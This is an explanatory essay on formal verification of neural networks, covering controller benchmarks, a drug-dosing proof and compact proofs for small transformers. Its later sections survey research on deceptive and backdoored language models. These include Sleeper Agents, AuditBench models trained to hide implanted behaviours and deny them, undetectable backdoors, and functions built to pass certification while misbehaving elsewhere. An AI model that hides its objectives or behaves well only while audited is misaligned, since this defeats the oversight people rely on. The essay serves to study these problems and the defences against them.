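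These tasks became the cersyve benchmark of the verification competition. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each settled all 12 of its questions in 2026, with six proofs and six counterexamples. For each task, the benchmark includes one V from before the final training and one from after it, so the six counterexamples are probably for the earlier versions. SuperSimple, which does not split cases, found all six counterexamples but proved nothing because its bounds over a whole state space were too loose.

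### Stability and Lyapunov functions

A system can stay in a safe region without ever reaching its target. In the example, a machine that starts at 1 stays there forever. To prove that a system returns to its target, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step until the system gets there. The function |x| works for all states strictly between −1 and 1. From 0.9, the machine goes to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0.

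For complicated systems, researchers train a network as the Lyapunov function and verify these conditions with the same loop of counterexamples and further training. The drone benchmark that only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved in full requires this type of stability proof. Yang and colleagues describe earlier work that produced verified neural Lyapunov functions for a humanoid robot and a quadrotor, each with six state variables. Training took hours and the verified regions were small, so a controller that must stay inside them has to be very cautious.

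### Following a system for a few seconds

Finding an invariant region can be difficult. A verifier can instead start from a set of initial states and compute, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could reach. This proves safety only up to a chosen time. The ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems compares such tools in a friendly competition every year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition for neural network controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks.

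In one benchmark, a network controls the acceleration of a car that follows another. The lead car brakes, and the tool has to prove that the distance between the cars stays above a safe limit for five seconds. The starting speeds vary by only 0.2 around 30 and 32, and the starting distance is between 79 and 100. All four tools proved this within about three seconds. The table shows running times in seconds on harder cases for the three tools that attempted the most benchmarks.

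| Benchmark | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary controller | 6 s | proved (412) | proved (135) | not proved |
| The same, controller trained on sets of states | 6 s | proved (2) | proved (22) | proved (8) |
| Quadrotor reaching a height | 5 s | proved (33) | proved (3,466) | only from a smaller starting set |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 10 s | only from a smaller starting set | unknown | – |
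| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | unknown | – | only from a smaller starting set |

The reduced starting sets can be much smaller than the originals. CORA cut each of the cart's four starting intervals to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach cut six intervals to a hundredth of their width, which leaves a trillionth of the volume. Simulations suggested that the quadrotor and docking controllers met their requirements from the full sets, so loose bounds probably prevented the proofs. The computed set of reachable states is always somewhat too large, and each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set, so the errors accumulate. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds takes 500 steps.

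A proof also depends on how the tool models the control loop. In the benchmarks, the network updates its output at fixed intervals, but the fourth tool, immrax, models it as reacting continuously. Under that assumption, immrax found that a pendulum controller violates its requirement. The other three tools proved that the same controller meets the requirement when it updates every 0.05 seconds.

Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, concerns a system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its specification requires safety for every acceleration a pilot may choose in response to an advisory. The participating tools checked fixed strategies, such as always choosing the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. Their counterexamples refute the full requirement for three of the four starting climb rates. For the remaining rate, their proofs cover the checked strategies but not a pilot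 who mixes them.

No controller in the competition has more than about a thousand neurons or 12 inputs. The verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025, when the organizers used the same benchmarks.

### Vancomycert: a dose limit for any number of doses

Vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections, damages the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high and fails to cure the infection if it is too low. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose a dose every 12 hours from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They proved that, in their model of the body, the drug concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

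The proof rests on a property of a single dose. If c is the concentration when the network chooses the dose, f(c) the dose, and p the highest concentration that one unit of the drug reaches on its own, then

c + p·f(c) ≤ the limit, for every c from zero up to the limit

If the limit is 20 and the concentration is 15, the new dose may add at most 5 at its peak. The interval between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to peak, so the drug left from earlier doses is already declining and contributes at most 15. The total therefore stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. The concentrations up to the limit thus form a forward invariant region.

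The nonlinear part of the model affects only the constant p, which leaves a linear condition on the network. The verifier Marabou can check this condition for all patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms, over stated ranges of temperature and white blood cell count. Sirman and colleagues used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove the step from one dose to any number of doses. Vehicle, a specification language, translates the same specification for Marabou and Rocq.

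The Rocq proof takes Marabou's answer as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou would invalidate the theorem. Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities, so near the limit Sirman and colleagues verify only that the dose is below a tiny threshold and then treat it as zero. The theorem adds up the doses given but omits any drug already in the patient's blood at the start, though the same argument should cover it if the network reads the true total.

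The medical assumptions matter more. The proof assumes that the patient's rates of absorption and elimination are known and that the body is one well-mixed volume. It also assumes the drug is taken by mouth, but doctors normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. Sirman and colleagues call the model simplified and present the method as applicable to any oral drug. They did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. A network that gave only negligible doses would satisfy the safety property and leave the infection untreated.

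### Accuracy over every input of a small transformer

For a controller, the verifier has to prove that a condition holds at every state. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved a lower bound on the share of all possible inputs that a transformer answers correctly. They shortened the proofs by using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned.

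The 151 models were trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, and they differ only in their random starting weights. Each has one attention head, no feed-forward layer, and vectors of 32 numbers. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can run a model on all of them. Doing so proves the model's exact accuracy, which is 99.92% on average. This method does not scale, because with ten numbers instead of four there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs.

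In these models, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer, and it copies whatever it attends to. For the input 10, 12, 5, 11, the attention weights are about 73% on the 12, 21% on the 11, 6% on the 10 and almost nothing on the 5, so 12 gets the highest score.

A shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Gross and colleagues showed that a model is right on 10, 12, 5, 11 if it is right on every sequence that has the same largest and last numbers and at most one other value, such as 10, 12, 10, 11 and 5, 12, 5, 11. The proof then only has to check combinations of three numbers, assuming the worst possible order for each. Lengthening the sequence from four numbers to ten would take only about six times as much computation.

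Still shorter proofs avoid listing the combinations of three. They rely on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number, and replace the matrix that determines attention with a much simpler one plus an error term. The proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out is as harmful as possible. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies. The table shows some of them, with averages over the 151 models.

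| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Combinations of two, simplified attention matrix | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Combinations of two, most simplified | 2 million | 28.3% |

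The averaging trick recovers precision much as better relaxations do for ReLU networks. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of y + (0.1z − y), where y is 0 or 1 and z lies between −1 and 1. Minimizing the two parts separately gives a bound of −1.1, because it uses y = 0 in the first part and y = 1 in the second. The average of the second part over z is −y. Moving this average into the first part cancels y and leaves 0.1z, which gives the true minimum of −0.1. The trick helps only where we know that a quantity varies much more with y than with z, which is the kind of fact that interpretability provides.

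An accuracy bound of 95.31% allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers, although the models average about 13,000. The bound also does not identify which inputs produce wrong answers. When an attacker chooses the inputs, it is therefore weaker than a condition proved at every input.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models whose attention matrix was closer to the simplified one, a clear but moderate correlation. Gross and colleagues conclude that proofs can be used to judge an explanation of a model's mechanism, since a wrong or incomplete explanation leads to a longer proof or a looser bound. They acknowledge that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insight into the models.

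*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts this idea in a framework for judging explanations of networks. It presents compact proofs as a way to test the accuracy and simplicity of any causal account of a model, however it was produced. One of the two follow-up studies it cites, by Wilson Wu and others in 2024, applied the method to small networks that combine the elements of a finite group. This task also has a finite list of inputs and an exact rule for the answer.

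The main obstacle to larger models is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The attention matrix is a product of four matrices, each close to a very simple one. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proved accuracy useless. Multiplying the matrices out avoids the problem but lengthens the proof. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up, and a deep network has many more layers in which they could. One of their suggestions is to estimate the typical error instead of bounding the worst case, but the result would no longer be a proof.

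### Why these proofs do not extend to general-purpose models

In all these cases, a computer can cover every input, because the inputs are either a few continuous quantities or a short list. Each case also has a formula that determines, for any input, whether the network behaved correctly. Correct behavior means keeping a distance above a limit, keeping a concentration below a limit, or outputting the largest of four numbers.

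A large language model meets neither condition. It has far too many possible input texts to list. The compact proofs show that listing every input is not always necessary, because someone who understands a model's mechanism can prove something about millions of inputs with far less computation than running them. But nobody understands a whole large model that well, and the noise problem would grow with its depth.

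The missing formula is the harder problem because more computation cannot supply it. No rule determines the correct answer to an arbitrary question the way one determines the largest of four numbers. A language model can meet both conditions when its job is narrow enough. For the robot on a grid, a program could list every prompt and check every move against a safety rule. Users value general-purpose models for handling requests that nobody listed in advance.

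## Models with hidden objectives: why a certificate says nothing about goals

A general-purpose model that behaves well in tests may not be pursuing the aims its developers intended, a concern that does not arise for a drug-dosing network. To study this, researchers train models to have unwanted behaviour and check whether auditors can find it. These models are also a good test of what a robustness certificate can reveal, because the researchers know what is hidden in them.

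### Language models trained to hide something

The backdoored digit classifier of 2021 changed its answer when one pixel was brighter than 0.05. Language models can have backdoors too. *Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by Evan Hubinger and others, describes language models whose deceptive behaviour persists through safety training. In 2025 Samuel Marks and others trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in its reward, and to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective searched for it in an "auditing game", and three found it.

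A team cannot repeat an auditing game once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor and gives it 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and has one of 14 behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and responds normally to everyone else. A third hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests that it is generating synthetic data.

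Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. After this training, the models often confessed to the behaviour when asked. To train them not to, the researchers used an automated program to elicit confessions and a language model to rewrite the replies without them. They trained half of the models on the rewritten replies alone, and the other half also on the original confessions as examples to avoid.

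The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had generated 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A second language model judged whether any guess was right. The table shows how often the auditor succeeded with different tools, over 16 runs for each model and tool.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
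| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words the tool dictates | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an existing auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal values meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and on the rewritten replies alone. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest models, which were trained on demonstrations, with the confessions as negative examples.

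Even these rates are generous, because one right guess in ten counts as a success. An auditor without an answer key would have to decide which guess to believe. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that a behaviour implanted by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely.

### Two functions with the same certificate

Suppose that a positive output means acceptable behaviour, and compare two functions of a single number x:

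f(x) = 1

g(x) = 1 − 100·ReLU(|x − 0.5| − 0.1)

Two ReLUs can compute the absolute value, so g is an ordinary ReLU network. Between 0.4 and 0.6 its outer ReLU returns zero, so f and g are identical there. A verifier can correctly prove that the output of either function stays positive within 0.1 of 0.5. At 0.7, however, f returns 1 and g returns −9, and g is negative for 78% of inputs between 0 and 1.

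A complete verifier would find the counterexample 0.7 if the user checked radius 0.2, but the user has to know that the wider region matters. A better verifier would not help with the original region, because the result there is already exact.

Adding more balls does not solve the problem unless they cover every input of interest. For any finite set of balls with centres xᵢ and radius ε, the function

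f(x) − 100·(the smallest value of ReLU(‖x − xᵢ‖∞ − ε) over all i)

agrees with f inside every ball and drops steeply outside them. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a function by accident. Someone who wants a model to pass an inspection could aim for something like it, though. The last stage of training in *AuditBench* has a similar effect, because it teaches a model to answer innocently in the situations that auditors are likely to create.

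### How much of the input space a ball covers

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, so all possible images together form a cube of volume 1. An L∞ ball of radius 8/255 is a smaller cube with sides of 16/255, and its volume is

(16/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴

Certifying all 60,000 images in the collection would cover at most about 10⁻³⁶⁸⁹ of the cube.

These numbers overstate the problem, because nearly every point in the cube looks like random noise that no camera will produce. Suppose the possible inputs form a square with sides of length 1, but the inputs that occur all lie on a horizontal line across the middle. A strip that extends 8/255 above and below the line covers only about 6% of the square but contains every input that occurs. Each further dimension in which real inputs do not vary divides the covered volume by about 16, and every real input is still covered.

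A certified region can also be large and contain no real input. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) describes certificates that a classifier's confidence stays low throughout a ball around an image of random noise. None of 200 such balls contained a training or test image. This was intended, since a classifier should be unsure about noise, but judging the balls by volume alone would overstate how informative they are.

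A better measure is the share of new inputs that fall inside balls around known ones. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) measured the distances between MNIST images of the same digit. Even the closest pairs were much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition, and the paper reports that balls around the training images cover 0% of the test images. For CIFAR-10, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) gives a minimum L∞ distance of 0.212 between training images of different classes, about seven times the usual radius. Balls of the usual radius around a ship and a truck therefore never overlap, which makes robust classification possible, but they leave a gap of at least 0.15 where nothing is proved.

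Researchers use small balls because they lack a better description of the inputs that matter. The set of "reasonable" inputs is hard to define even for handwritten digits, according to *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019), and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) adds that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition.

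Geng and colleagues defined the region by the network's activity. For each digit, they recorded which ReLUs are active, and which are inactive, on at least 99% of its training images. The certified region contains every input that produces this pattern, however far it is from any training image. Marabou proved that all inputs with the pattern for 1 get the label 1. That pattern occurs in 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%).

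The 84% is a large improvement on 0%, although it applies to one digit. The pattern describes how the network reacts to a picture, not what the picture shows. An input that activates a hidden behaviour may well produce a different pattern, and the proof would not cover that input.

### Stable answers can be bad answers

Local robustness requires the answer to stay the same, whether or not it is a good one. The function g is negative everywhere between 0.8 and 1, so a verifier can certify its bad behaviour around 0.9. The nearest sign change is 0.29 away from 0.9 but only 0.11 away from 0.5, so the certified radius can be larger where g's behaviour is bad. The certified digits that people read as different numbers were a milder case, since the network's answer was right at the centre of the ball.

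A backdoored model that always responds the same way to its trigger is also robust around inputs that contain the trigger. *AuditBench* includes a model that always flatters the user, and its consistency would help it pass a robustness check.

A specification can restrict the answer itself, as the ACAS Xu properties did, but then someone has to write down which answers are acceptable in which situations.

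### Goals appear in many choices

A system has a goal, in the ordinary sense, if its choices in different situations tend to bring about the same result. A delivery robot with the goal of reaching a door must turn left in one corridor and right in another, and take a new route if someone moves the door. If an obstacle is directly ahead, the robot must pass on one side or the other, so there is usually a position from which a tiny shift changes its choice from left to right. It fails a local robustness check at that position, although its goal is the same whichever way it turns.

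Most of the behaviours in *AuditBench* can't be identified from one answer either. If the model that favours Russia sides with it in a particular dispute, this may be a fair reading of the facts, so the preference shows only as a pattern across many answers. Another model becomes drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, which a single answer can't show. Certificates for single outputs guarantee little about such sequences. The ACAS Xu collisions showed this, since they violated none of the ten verified properties.

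To prove that the model has no preference for Russia, one would need a formula for a statement such as "on every policy question, the answer favours Russia no more than the evidence supports". No one has a formula that determines whether a text is a policy question, whom an answer favours or what the evidence supports.

One response is to specify the acceptable effects of a system's actions rather than its goals. *A Framework for Ensuring Robust and Reliable AI Systems* calls such approaches "guaranteed safe AI". They need a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The vancomycin proof used a model of drug absorption, a concentration limit, and Marabou and Rocq together as the verifier. If a network could not push the concentration past the limit, it would be harmless in that respect even if it had a bad goal.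 For a system that writes arbitrary text to people, however, the specification would have to cover most of what people care about, and the model would have to predict how readers react.

### What complete knowledge of behaviour leaves open

Even if a verifier could establish what a model does in every possible situation, this would not determine the model's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function (a number for each action in each situation) from its behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognized in one of the field's first papers that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For instance, doubling every reward does not change what an agent prefers. Observing an agent that acts optimally in many different environments removes much of the rest.

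Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. An observer who knows the whole policy π can only conclude that p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

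Take an agent that always chooses the left of two doors. At least three explanations fit everything it will ever do:

| Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | chooses the higher reward |
| −1 | 0 | chooses the lower reward |
| 0 | 0 | always chooses left, whatever the rewards |

An assistant that accepted the explanation in the middle row would try to get the agent through the right door.

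People usually choose the simplest of such explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program) and argue that this preference does not help. Any explanation of a policy has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can hardly be much simpler than the policy itself. The explanations in the table are barely more complex than the policy, because each adds only a few short instructions to it. A realistic account of a person's wishes and biases is longer. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner undo the reversal also adds almost no length, so an explanation with the opposite goal is always about as simple as the right one. The result is only partly formal, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language and the argument assumes a reasonable one.

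Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as rational or valuable, and that observation cannot supply them. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. Their paper is about human preferences, but the argument applies equally to a network's outputs, because a policy is only a function from situations to actions.

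People ask about a model's goals because they want to predict its behaviour in situations that nobody has checked. Someone who knew every action a model would ever take could check the actions directly and would not need to know its goal, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model. A model that is honest and a model that is honest only while people are watching can pass the same tests, and the difference between their goals matters in situations that the tests left out. Developers can also examine a network's weights and internal values, which gives them evidence that observers of a person lack.

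### Computing a certificate for each new input

The objection about small regions assumes that the certificates are for a fixed set of test images. A developer can instead compute a certificate for each input as it arrives. This takes too long with complete verifiers or randomized smoothing, but Lipschitz networks need only one run. For a network whose Lipschitz constant (the most it can magnify a change) is L, and a top score that leads by m, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

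m/(√2·L) for L2 distance and m/(2L) for L∞ distance

Each input then has its own certified region, even if the input is unlike anything in the training data. An operator could ignore any answer whose certified radius is too small.

The constant L also limits how fast the network's output can change everywhere, including at untested inputs. If a function with L = 1 returns 1 at x = 0.5, it returns at least 0.8 at x = 0.7. This limit rules out g, whose output falls by 100 for every unit of change in x. But the limit only makes changes gradual, so an input far enough away can still get a completely different answer. For example, the same function could return −1 at x = 2.5.

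An input that contains a trigger gets a certificate for the triggered answer, just as the altered photographs got certificates for wrong labels. Language models are also harder to certify because nearly all of them use standard attention layers, which, unlike the other standard layers, do not have a finite Lipschitz constant.

### Ruling out small triggers

A sound certificate at radius 0.1 rules out every backdoor trigger that changes pixels by at most 0.1, such as the one-pixel trigger from 2021 that MIPVerify missed. Typical triggers are more conspicuous. For example, a small white square in a black corner has an L∞ size of 1, so it is outside every certified ball in use.

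A verifier can address such triggers if the specification describes them. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, consider a stamp of limited size that replaces the same pixels in every image and makes the network return a label chosen by the attacker. They want to prove that no stamp succeeds on 90% of images or more. Their program draws five images at random and, for each possible position of the stamp, uses linear bounds to work out which pixel values could make each image get that label. If no stamp at any position could work on all five images, the network is immune on that set.

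A stamp that works on 90% of images would work on all five images in a random set with a probability of about 0.9⁵, or 59%. If such a stamp existed, at most 41% of random sets would be immune, meaning that no stamp works on all five images. The program therefore draws sets until it has enough evidence that the true share of immune sets is above or below 41%. For one small MNIST network with three layers of ten neurons and the attacker's label 0, it stopped after 95 sets. This is the smallest number possible with the chosen settings, so every set must have been immune.

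Pham and Sun report that they could verify most of the networks that had no deliberate backdoors. For some of these networks, they also found stamps that no one had planted but that had a fairly high success rate. Their guarantee is statistical and covers only one type of trigger. It excludes triggers that differ from image to image, which they consider a much harder problem. A trigger in a language model can be even less like a stamp. In *AuditBench*, it can be the fact that a user works for Anthropic, which people can express in many different ways.

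Finding triggers is also harder in principle than checking robustness. Wurm (2026) explains in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that checking robustness involves one kind of choice, whether any altered input changes the answer, while finding a trigger involves two, because some trigger must produce the attacker's answer on every input that contains it. For triggers with a limited set of possible pixel values, Wurm proves that deciding whether such a trigger exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Even with access to a perfect robustness verifier, no program could decide this in polynomial time unless the hierarchy collapses, which most specialists consider unlikely.

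This result concerns the hardest cases, and many actual backdoors may be easy to find. A separate result by Goldwasser and others, which Wurm describes, is more worrying for anyone buying a model from an untrusted supplier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant a backdoor so that no efficient program can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a weaker attacker, whose method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing time, defending against this attacker is exactly as hard as learning the function. With limited time, defending is easier than learning, but still impossible for functions complex enough that their workings can be hidden.

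### A learned overseer as the specification

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that if nobody can write a formula for acceptable behaviour, a network might learn one. He was mainly concerned with what he called malign failures, in which a system keeps acting competently but pursues a goal that nobody intended. A system confused by an unusual input can also do damage, but he thought it neither necessary nor possible to prevent every failure of that kind.

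In Christiano's proposal, a trusted overseer judges whether an action is acceptable, and a model of that overseer becomes the specification. If o(x, y) is a network that returns a positive number when output y is acceptable for input x, the property to verify is

o(x, f(x)) > 0 for every x in X

Since f and o are both networks, together they form one larger network that an ordinary verifier can accept, as with the value functions that define safe regions for controllers. The overseer's model can be slow because only the verifier needs it, not the deployed system. Verification would then transfer the reliability of a slow model to a fast one.

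No formula expresses a model's goals, so this approach considers whether each action is acceptable, which a formula can at least approximate. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts the same idea from Christiano. By its standard, people could be satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward, even without knowing the model's goals.

The proof can only be as good as o. Christiano acknowledged that the proposal shifts the problem to the model of the overseer. That model is a trained network, so it will accept some bad outputs. If developers train f to satisfy o, f may learn to produce exactly these outputs, and the verifier would approve them. Christiano's remedy was to build up trust in stages, starting with an overseer for a small range of simple questions and using each verified model to help build the overseer for the next stage.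 An undetected error at the start would carry through all later stages.

The set X still has to be specified, and the verifier has to handle both networks at once. An overseer that can judge arbitrary text would have to be a large language model, but proofs about whole language models have reached GPT-2 only for regions that contain a single text. Christiano thought that verification might be feasible if developers trained the model to be easy to verify and if the model satisfied the property by a comfortable margin. He did not consider any of his approaches to specification satisfactory on its own.

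Researchers have tried using a learned judge without certifying it. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a classifier filters the text that a language model proposes for a story, to avoid injuries in the story. People used a special tool to search for inputs on which the classifier failed, and the classifier was then trained on those inputs. This kind of search can handle far larger models than a verifier can, but any failures it misses remain in the system.

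### Evidence from audits and from inside the network

Christiano also argued that inspecting a network's internal values could reveal a hidden objective before anything triggers it, because training makes a network competent only at what it practises. A competent harmful action must therefore use abilities that are active on ordinary inputs, where an inspector can look for them. This reasoning would not apply to a backdoor that someone deliberately trained into the network.

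*AuditBench* offers some support. Most of its tools for reading a model's internal values use only 50 general questions, none chosen to provoke the hidden behaviour. One model is sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws come up. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with a tool that breaks internal values down into interpretable features, because features related to government and regulation led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with a tool that describes internal values in ordinary language.

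These gains did not extend to the harder models. For models that had learned not to confess, the tools for reading or changing internal values lowered the average success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Some tools also produced false evidence. Models that a tool had made "more honest" often admitted to faults they did not have, which wasted the auditor's time.

The black-box tools found one behaviour that no internal tool did. When prompted to write the user's next message, the model that flatters Anthropic researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This revealed the trigger, so the auditor did not have to guess it. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

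An audit that finds nothing is weaker evidence. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and audits never raise a false alarm. If an audit finds 87% of hidden behaviours, the best rate in *AuditBench* for any type of model, a clean result lowers the probability that a model has one from 10% to about 1.5%. If it finds only 22%, the average for the hardest models, a clean result lowers the probability only to 8%. A local robustness certificate would leave it at 10% if models with and without the behaviour are equally likely to get one, as f and g are.
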